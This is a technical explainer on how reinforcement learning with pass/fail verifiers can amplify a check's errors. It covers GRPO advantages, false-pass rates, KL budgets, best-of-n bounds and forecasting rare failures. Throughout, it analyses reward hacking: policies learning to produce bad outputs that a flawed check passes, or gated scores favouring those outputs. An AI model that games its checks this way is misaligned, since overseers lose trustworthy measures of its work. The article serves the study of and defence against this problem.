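# Pass/fail checks in language-model training: how optimization finds their errors

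## What a pass/fail check does in training and the two ways it can be wrong

In language-model training, a pass/fail check is an automatic procedure that marks a model's output as pass or fail. Some checks compare the last line of a solution with an answer key. Others run a program against a set of tests, or have a classifier or a second language model judge the output. Checks are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that comes after the model has learned from a large body of text. The model produces outputs and receives a number, called the reward, for each. The check determines which outputs can receive a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with the highest rewards.

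Every practical check passes some bad outputs and fails some good ones. A developer can measure how often this happens on a fixed sample before training starts, and the error rates may look very low. But the model then changes in response to the check's results, and after a thousand rounds its outputs may be very different from the sample.

### One round of training

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each prompt. The *reference model* is the same model before this training began.

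Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has become the usual algorithm for training against a check. The older algorithm it replaced, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an output ought to score. GRPO does without that model. It draws several outputs for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the standard of comparison. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps:

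1. **Sample.** The policy produces a group of G outputs for a prompt.
2. **Score.** Each output i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm works out the average m and the standard deviation d of the group's rewards. It then turns each reward into an *advantage*, which is its distance from m in units of d:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

4. **Update.** The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less probable. Larger advantages push harder.

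Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and 4 outputs in a group of 16 pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one of the 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

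So a lone pass among failures gets the strongest push. This is desirable when the pass is a correct solution to a hard problem. But the formula contains only rewards, so a bad output that passed the check would get the same +3.87. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the field by Gupta and Joshi (2026), notes that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts" (a verifier is a check on correctness).

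DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained for 10,400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each step used 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs, far more than any person could read.

### The check as the whole reward, and the check as a gate

A check can supply the entire reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for this arrangement. The reward is a fixed constant if the check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Developers had previously relied mostly on a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that they are prone to reward hacking (the policy scores well without doing the task) in large-scale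 training. It used answer-matching rules for mathematics and a compiler with predefined test cases for code.

Many developers want to reward more than correctness, such as clear reasoning or good style. The simplest way is to add the scores together, but then an output that fails the check can still earn something from the other score. A *gate* prevents this. Write s for the other score and c for the check's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward is then

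$$r = s \cdot c$$

An output that passes the check receives its score s, and one that fails receives 0 regardless of s. When there are several checks, their verdicts are multiplied, so a single failure makes the reward 0. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of gate for open-ended writing and instruction-following. A language model judges which of a prompt's criteria the output meets, and s is the share it meets. The gates are extra criteria written to forbid tricks that the policy has already used. An output that meets nine of ten ordinary criteria receives 0.9, or 0 if it violates any of the extra criteria.

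There is some evidence that gating helps. *H$^2$R* (2026) trains a model on mathematics with a score for reasoning quality and a gate for correctness. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect responses received high reasoning scores. This is because the score measures how well-structured an argument is, and a model can copy the conclusion and pad it with invalid steps. The trained model reached 45.65% with the gate and 39.13% with a weighted sum of the two scores.

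A gate keeps bad outputs from earning reward only if the check never passes one. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), which gates a bonus for resemblance to expert solutions, states that its gate ensures the method never rewards an incorrect answer, but that depends on the same condition. When the check does pass a bad output, that output receives all of s, which may well be high. The protection a gate gives therefore depends entirely on how rarely the check passes bad outputs.

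### Two errors, and two opposite names for each

An output is either good or bad, and the check either passes it or fails it. That leaves four cases:

| | The check passes it | The check fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | correct pass | false rejection |
| **Bad output** | false pass | correct rejection |

The *false-pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that pass, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of good outputs that fail. Neither rate depends on the other. For example, a check that fails every output has a false-pass rate of zero and a false-rejection rate of 100%.

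The research literature has older names for these errors, "false positive" and "false negative", but two groups of researchers use them in opposite senses. Researchers who build detectors of harmful content call an item positive when the detector flags it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, therefore defines the false-negative rate as the proportion of unsafe content that the detector classifies as safe, and *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a detector of unsafe prompts, follows the same convention. Researchers who work on verifiers call an answer positive when the verifier accepts it, so the false positives in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) are incorrect solutions that earned a reward.

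| Error | Name in papers on detectors | Name in papers on verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | false negative | false positive |
| False rejection | false positive | false negative |

A "false-positive rate of 1%" can mean that a check blocks 1% of good outputs or that it passes 1% of bad ones. Anyone who carries a figure from one literature to the other without looking up the definition may confuse the two errors and misjudge how safe the check is. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

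Counting either error requires a standard of good and bad that is separate from the check. Egashira and colleagues call this a ground-truth verifier and point out that it often takes too many resources to run in training, or is technically impossible. The usual substitute is a sample of *audit labels*, which are verdicts from a more trustworthy source than the check, such as an expert or a much larger test suite. The count also depends on the standard chosen. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false pass. It would be a correct pass if the aim were right answers only. The labels can also be wrong. In *GLiGuard*, closer inspection showed that a notable portion of the apparent false rejections were defensible flags on prompts that the benchmark had labelled safe.

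### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs from a model, and experts label 1,000 of them bad and 9,000 good. The check passes 1% of the bad outputs and 98% of the good ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Bad | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,830 | 1,170 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,830 outputs that pass, 10 are bad, so the *bad share of passes* is 0.11%, which looks harmless. This is the figure that matters for what the model learns, because only passing outputs earn a reward.

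But it describes the model that produced the sample, and training will change that model. Training optimizes the probability of a pass, which is 0.883 in this example. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) formalize this point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They split the policy's behaviour into the probability that an output passes and the share of passing outputs that are bad, which they call the "hacked share", and observe that the training objective depends only on the probability of a pass. As that probability rises, the hacked share may rise, fall or stay the same.

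Two hypothetical outcomes show how much the effect of training can vary. In the first, the model gets better at the task, and the 990 bad outputs that used to fail become good ones. The check passes 98% of the 9,990 good outputs, so about 9,800 outputs now pass in total, and the bad share of passes is still about 0.10%. In the second, the 10 bad outputs that passed all had something in common, and the model learns to produce that kind of output in place of the 990. All 1,000 bad outputs now pass, along with the same 8,820 good ones, which raises the bad share of passes to 10.2%, about ninety times the original figure.

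The reward is almost the same in both cases, 0.980 in the first and 0.982 in the second. A developer who watched only the reward could not tell them apart and would, if anything, prefer the second. The *static* false-pass rate, measured on the original fixed sample, would not help either, because it is 1% in both. The developer would need the *on-policy* figures, measured on what the model now produces. The remaining sections discuss why the 0.11% may not hold through training and how one might know in advance whether it will.

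### Errors that recur and errors that do not

Much depends on whether the ten false passes had anything in common. Egashira and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error on this basis.

The chance of a *random* error depends only on whether the output is good or bad, not on anything else about the prompt or the output. Suppose a check passes every good output and also passes each bad output with 1% probability, drawn afresh on every attempt. If the developer resubmitted a bad output that had passed, it would have a 1% chance of passing again, the same as any other bad output. The policy can't learn a feature that makes bad outputs more likely to pass, so the false-pass rate stays at 1% throughout training.

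A *systematic* error depends on the prompt and the output. For example, the check might pass any answer that contains a certain word, or any number close enough to the right one. Every output with that property then passes, including new ones. A *blind spot* is a recurring kind of bad output that the check always passes. The policy can learn to produce it more often, which raises the false-pass rate even though the check hasn't changed. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the task was to add decimal numbers, and the check accepted near misses. The false-pass rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps.

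False rejections can be systematic too. The same experiments include one check that rejects correct answers in a particular notation and another that rejects correct answers in English. The policy can learn to avoid the rejected notation or language.

A static error rate does not distinguish unrelated errors from repeated instances of one blind spot, since ten of either in a thousand verdicts gives 1%. Running the check twice on the same output helps a little when the check is a language model whose verdicts vary. It does not help with a fixed rule or a deterministic test suite, which gives the same output the same verdict every time. Those errors will recur, and the open question is whether the policy can find them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false pass *exploitable* only if the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

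### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Figures from a fixed sample become less reliable as the policy moves away from the model that produced the sample. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, a policy π and a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

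For each output y drawn from the policy, we divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over many draws, measured in *nats*. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that gives 90% to the first answer and 10% to the second diverges from the reference model by 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them in the formula gives 0.51 nats. Real outputs consist of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the logarithms for each token add up, so a small shift at each token can produce a large divergence over a long answer.

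Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the price of each nat. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list the problems this penalty is meant to limit, among them the loss of earlier abilities and the over-optimization of a flawed reward. The most a policy may move, in nats, is its *KL budget*.

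The penalty is often a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.001, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set it to zero. While training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from a recent version of the model and did not directly limit drift from the original. A fixed reference model and a larger β are not enough to solve the problem, because Shah and colleagues show that the way GRPO usually applies the penalty gives a biased estimate of its gradient and so does not optimize the objective above. To know how far the policy has moved since the check's error rates were measured, a developer has to compute its divergence from the model that produced the sample used to measure them.

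## How sample count and KL budget make rare errors common

Suppose a check misses an error that appears in only one of every 10,000 outputs from the reference model. A developer who audits a few hundred outputs will probably never see it. Training can still make the error common, within limits set by the sample count and the KL budget. The sample count matters because the policy ordinarily has to produce the error before the reward can reinforce it. The KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. The calculations below assume the worst case, in which the reward favors the error over every alternative. Whether this holds depends on what else passes the check.

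### How many outputs it takes to hit the error

Write ε for the probability that one output from the reference model contains the error. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all n of them are free of it is (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

| Outputs drawn (n) | Error of one in 10,000 | Error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
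| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

When nε is well below 1, the chance of seeing at least one error in n outputs is roughly nε, but this approximation becomes inaccurate as nε approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It produces one harmful output a day on average, but on 37% of days it produces none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires about 3/ε outputs, or 30,000 if the error rate is one in 10,000.

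A training run easily draws more than 30,000 outputs, a number few developers can audit. A run with 256 outputs per step and 500 steps draws 128,000. An error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in such a run, and a one-in-a-million error has a 12% chance. Over the 5.3 million outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the one-in-a-million error would have a 99.5% chance. These figures assume the policy stays the same as the reference model. In a real run, the error's probability ε changes at every step, and it may climb quickly once the reward has reinforced a first example.

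Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful output repeated sampling reveals. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. A judge model marked which responses were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, single response | Same, after 10,000 responses |
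|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests through these mistakes alone. The Olmo result suggests the judge's error rate is lower. Even if every flag on that model were a mistake, the rate would be only about one in 50,000. That rate would explain 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the increase is probably real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's responses than on Olmo's.

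### How much divergence it takes to make the error common

Once the policy has found the error, the KL budget limits how far the error's probability can rise. Suppose training raises this probability from ε to q. We can find the smallest KL divergence that allows this by sorting all possible outputs into those that contain the error and those that do not.

An output y in the error bin has probability q · π(y | error) under the policy and ε · π<sub>ref</sub>(y | error) under the reference model. The logarithm of their ratio is then ln(q/ε) plus a term that compares the two models within the bin. The other bin works the same way. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives

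$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{q \ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}}_{\text{between the bins}} + \underbrace{q\,\text{KL}_{\text{error}} + (1-q)\,\text{KL}_{\text{rest}}}_{\text{within the bins}}$$

Divergences are never negative, so the total is at least as large as the first part. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which states that processing the outputs of two distributions in the same way never increases the divergence between them. The processing here keeps only whether an output contains the error.

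The policy can reach this minimum, but only by multiplying the probability of every output in the error bin by q/ε and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs by a common factor. The minimum KL divergences, in nats, are as follows.

| Raise the error to | From one in 10,000 | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 12.1 |
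| 100% | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Rarity gives little protection against an error, because the KL divergence needed to make it common depends on the logarithm of its initial probability. If the error starts out a hundred times rarer, bringing it to 50% takes only 2.3 more nats. The first part of the increase also takes very little, since 0.08 nats is enough for the policy to make a one-in-a-million error 10,000 times as common.

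### Selecting the best of n compared with concentrating on one error

A common way to put a given amount of search on the same scale is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the reference model is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see where this comes from, rank the outputs by score and let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, its density is nu<sup>n−1</sup>, and the divergence between these two distributions is

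$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derives the bound from the data-processing inequality. He proves that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. For finitely many outputs, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = one in a billion, that is 0.002 nats. Long free-form answers are usually improbable enough for the formula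 to be close, but short ones may not be.

The formula's value can be far too high for a check that returns only pass or fail, because all passing outputs tie. If 88.3% of outputs pass, as in the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, selection can at most remove the failures. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed ln(1/0.883), or 0.12 nats, however large n becomes. When a gate multiplies the verdict by a finer score, the score breaks the ties and the divergence can approach the formula's value.

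Suppose a one-in-a-million error has the highest score. Best-of-1,000 uses about 5.9 nats of KL and raises the error's probability to 0.1%. A policy that used the same 5.9 nats on that error alone would raise it to about 48%. The results differ because best-of-n spreads its KL over the whole ranking, raising the probability of everything near the top, and can never make any output more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so a KL figure taken from best-of-n experiments can make a trained policy look much safer than it is.

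Training gets past the ceiling through repeated rounds. Suppose a policy learned to reproduce the results of best-of-16 perfectly, and the next round drew its 16 outputs from this new policy. Five such rounds would be equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, which would bring the one-in-a-million error to 65%. Each round needs only 16 draws per selected output because the policy already reproduces the results of earlier selection. Real training is less efficient, and it still has to draw the error a first time.

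### What earlier work found about KL and flawed rewards

Plotting reward against KL owes much to research on learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained against a proxy reward and compared it with a "gold" reward that stood in for human preferences. As Mroueh recounts, the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n, while the gold reward fell as the policy drifted further from the reference model. Mroueh shows that when very high rewards are sufficiently rare under the reference model, this square-root relationship is an upper bound on the improvement in reward for any training algorithm.

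If very high rewards are more common than that, the ceiling disappears. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, and without being any more useful. Suppose outputs with a reward of at least a million have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. If a policy produced them once in a thousand outputs, they would add at least 1,000 to its average reward, and the two-bin formula gives a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats.

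Optimization can't exploit a pass/fail reward to that extent, since no output earns more than 1. The same is true of a gated reward if the developer caps the score it multiplies. For bounded rewards in general, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the probability of any event changes by at most √(KL/2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this inequality to bound how much further a measured reward can depart from the true one, and warns that the bound can be loose and does not guarantee improvement. It is very loose for rare errors. At 1.06 nats, it allows an error's probability to rise by 73 percentage points, whereas the two-bin formula shows that a one-in-a-million error can reach only 10%. The two-bin formula is therefore better when ε is known.

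### Why a KL limit gives limited protection

If the KL divergence on a prompt stays below 0.08 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million error on that prompt cannot rise above 1%. But developers seldom set a limit that tight, and the usual limit applies to the average over prompts. With an average of 0.1 nats, the policy can diverge by 13.8 nats on one prompt in 138 and not at all on the rest. The error would then be certain on those prompts, though the average would look harmless. If the policy instead spread the 0.1 nats evenly, the error would appear in about 1.2% of outputs on every prompt.

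KL also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Raising the probability of a correct solution from 1% to 90% requires a KL of at least 3.8 nats. A budget of 3.8 nats would also let the policy raise the probability of an error from one in a million to about 32%. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions with a KL penalty. A stronger penalty moved the models' behavior back towards where it started, whether the change had been harmful or beneficial. Moya and colleagues prove that regularization using only the policy and the check cannot guarantee fewer false passes without also losing correct outputs.

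A penalty in the reward also has to be strong enough to matter. Under the objective E[r] − β · KL, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each output with reward r by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this multiplies the odds of passing by e<sup>1/β</sup>. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 72 billion. If a one-in-a-million error were the only output that passed, the ideal policy would produce it almost every time. Keeping the error below 1% of outputs would take a β of at least 0.11. When correct outputs also pass, their probabilities rise by the same factor as the error's. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, note that the mix of passing outputs for each prompt then matches the reference model's, although actual training can depart from this ideal.

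### The KL values that training runs report

Few KL measurements have been published, and the unit greatly affects their size. *Per response* means the sum over all tokens, and *per token* means that sum divided by the number of tokens. The figures in nats above are per response.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a final divergence of 0.082 nats per token, averaged over eight runs, and describes the drift as mild. The runs used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no pass/fail check. The divergence was measured on a fixed set of reference answers, so any conversion is rough. At 0.082 nats per token, a 170-token response would accumulate 13.9 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million error certain.

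*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports KL figures for reinforcement learning on language models that run their input through the same layers repeatedly. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084. In an unsuccessful run on MATH, a harder set, it reached only 0.003. If 0.084 is a figure per response, it would be enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million error to just over 1%. If it is per token, the total over a 200-token response would be more than enough to make the error certain. The runs also show why a developer can't simply require a very low KL. *Closing the Loop* treats a growing divergence as a sign that training is working, and four further runs that stayed near 0.0002 had barely changed the model.

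Some papers report how far the policy moves in one step. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that this distance stays small even in a run with no KL penalty, and argues that the training algorithm keeps each step close to the current policy. But small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose each step raises the odds of a one-in-a-million error by 5% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence of each step is then at most about 0.0003 nats, yet the error's probability reaches 50% after fewer than 300 steps. The total divergence, measured per response and broken down by prompt, is therefore a more useful figure than the distance moved in one step.

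### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

These calculations all require a value for ε, which a small sample with no errors doesn't provide. Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, draw responses from this altered model, and mark the harmful ones. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight over all responses, counting harmless ones as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful responses. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary draws would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful response. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

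Their results also show how much ε can depend on the prompt. Phi-4's estimated probability of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. An error that is very rare on the prompts a developer tests may therefore be common on others in the training set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation between prompts by using a small sample of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a behavior. For each sampled prompt, they measure the probability p of the behavior, which can be informative even if no sampled output shows the behavior. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score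 higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, which they extend to make the forecast.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same number. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a factor of 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a p of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 1.7%.

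Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. Fitting a log-normal distribution gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method. The method is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one in most cases, but not to set a precise KL budget.

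Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight far beyond the sample. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the sample includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the total. By the formula for repeated draws, a set of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one adversarial prompt, but a sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, so a line fitted to the smaller sample will probably describe only the ordinary prompts.

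The method also failed on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. It is also hard to know in advance when a forecast will fail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, describes extrapolations as inherently difficult to evaluate because the data needed to test them are missing.

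Jones and colleagues hold both the model and the source of prompts fixed, but reinforcement learning changes the model, so a developer would have to repeat the forecast as training proceeds. Both forecasting and importance sampling also require a way to recognize the behavior being measured, so they can estimate how common a known type of false pass is but can't reveal a type that nobody has thought to look for.

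## Working out what share of passing outputs will be bad

The KL budget and the number of samples limit how common an error can become when the reward favors it over everything else. Usually, though, good outputs also pass the check. The share of passing outputs that is bad then depends on how often the reference model produces good and bad passing outputs, and on how much reward each kind earns. We can calculate this share in advance for an ideal policy, which exactly maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. Actual training can produce a higher or lower share.

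For a single prompt, write p for the probability that the reference model's output is good, t for the share of good outputs that pass, and f for the false-pass rate. Among passing outputs, the odds of bad to good are

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{t\,p}$$

In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, p is 0.9, t is 0.98 and f is 0.01. The odds are 10 to 8,820, or 1 to 882, so the bad share of passing outputs is 0.11%. The calculations below treat those 10,000 outputs as answers to one prompt.

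### When the check is the whole reward

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the formula behind the ideal policy of the previous section, which holds for any reward r:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z is the rescaling constant. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the equation for r and put the result into the training objective. The objective becomes

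$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and e<sup>r/β</sup> as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same form covers both rewards based on human preferences and rewards from automatic checks.

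With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training multiplies the probability of every passing output by e<sup>1/β</sup>/Z. This factor cancels when we divide the bad passes by all the passes, so the share of passing outputs that are bad stays at 0.11% for every value of β. Li and colleagues prove this and call such training a filter. In the example, training with a small β helps because the failing outputs almost disappear, and the share of all outputs that are bad falls from 10% to about 0.11%.

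The result does not depend on measuring drift by KL divergence. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's. The optimal policy still multiplies the probabilities of all passing outputs by the same factor.

It does depend on some limit on drift. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with its failing outputs removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the filtered model and proves that it is closer to the reference model, in KL divergence, than any other policy that always passes. With no penalty, the objective does not favor the filtered model, because a policy that always produces the same false pass earns the same average reward of 1.

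The policy also inherits the reference model's bad share only within each prompt, so the share across prompts can change. Suppose 90% of outputs pass on an easy prompt and 0.1% of those passes are bad, while 1% pass on a hard prompt and half of those are bad. If the reference model answers both prompts equally often, the hard prompt supplies one pass in 91, and the bad share across both prompts is 0.65%. An ideal policy with a small β passes almost every time on both prompts, so the hard prompt supplies about half of the passes. The bad share across both prompts rises to about 25%, even though the share within each prompt is unchanged.

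Li and colleagues derive the size of this shift and find that the pooled share rises whenever prompts with low pass rates have larger bad shares. In their test case, a small model answering 64 multiplication problems, the pooled share would rise by 5.7 percentage points under pure filtering. A developer who tracks only the pooled share could mistake this increase for a policy learning to exploit the check. The extra bad outputs are real either way, but improving answers on the hard prompts would remove more of them than searching for a new exploit.

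### When a gate multiplies a second score

When a gate multiplies the verdict by a score s, passing outputs no longer grow by the same factor, because each one grows in proportion to e<sup>s/β</sup>. The odds of bad to good among passes become

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{s/\beta} \text{ over bad passes}}{\text{average of } e^{s/\beta} \text{ over good passes}}$$

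where both averages are over the reference model's outputs. Suppose every bad pass scores higher than every good pass by the same amount. An advantage of 6.9β multiplies the odds by about 1,000. In the example, 10 bad passes against 8,820 good ones become the equivalent of 10,000 against 8,820, and the bad share rises from 0.11% to 53%.

The table gives the result for other advantages, along with each advantage's size in points of score at β = 0.04 (from *DeepSeekMath*) and β = 0.001 (from *DeepSeek-R1*).

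| Score advantage of bad passes | In points, β = 0.04 | In points, β = 0.001 | Bad share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.11% |
| 2β | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.83% |
| 4β | 0.16 | 0.004 | 5.8% |
| 6.9β | 0.28 | 0.007 | 53% |
| 10β | 0.40 | 0.010 | 96% |

At the smaller β, an advantage of less than one point on a 100-point scale is enough to make most passes bad.

The main reason to distrust a low static error rate on a gate is that the policy can gain from bad behavior only through the check's errors. In the example, the check catches 990 of the 1,000 bad outputs, and those gain nothing from s. If bad behavior raises s, the policy gets that gain only from the 10 false passes. Adding the two scores together would have spread the gain over all 1,000 bad outputs.

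The average of e<sup>s/β</sup> also gives great weight to the highest scores. Suppose that nine of the ten bad passes score the same as the good ones and the tenth scores 0.3 higher. The bad passes then score 0.03 higher on average. If each of them scored 0.03 higher, the bad share at β = 0.04 would be 0.24%, but with the whole advantage on one output, it is 17%. A developer who compares only average scores can therefore miss the problem, and should compare the best-scoring bad passes with the best-scoring good ones. Korbak and colleagues show that with no KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever has the highest reward. If that output is a false pass, the bad share is 100%.

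This argument holds only if bad passes score higher than good ones or are easier to produce. If good passes had the advantage of 6.9β instead, the bad share would fall to about one in 900,000. Which case applies depends on the score. Developers often add a gate because they have seen the policy raise its score by some trick, as with the extra criteria in CARE. In those cases, bad outputs probably have a score advantage from the start.

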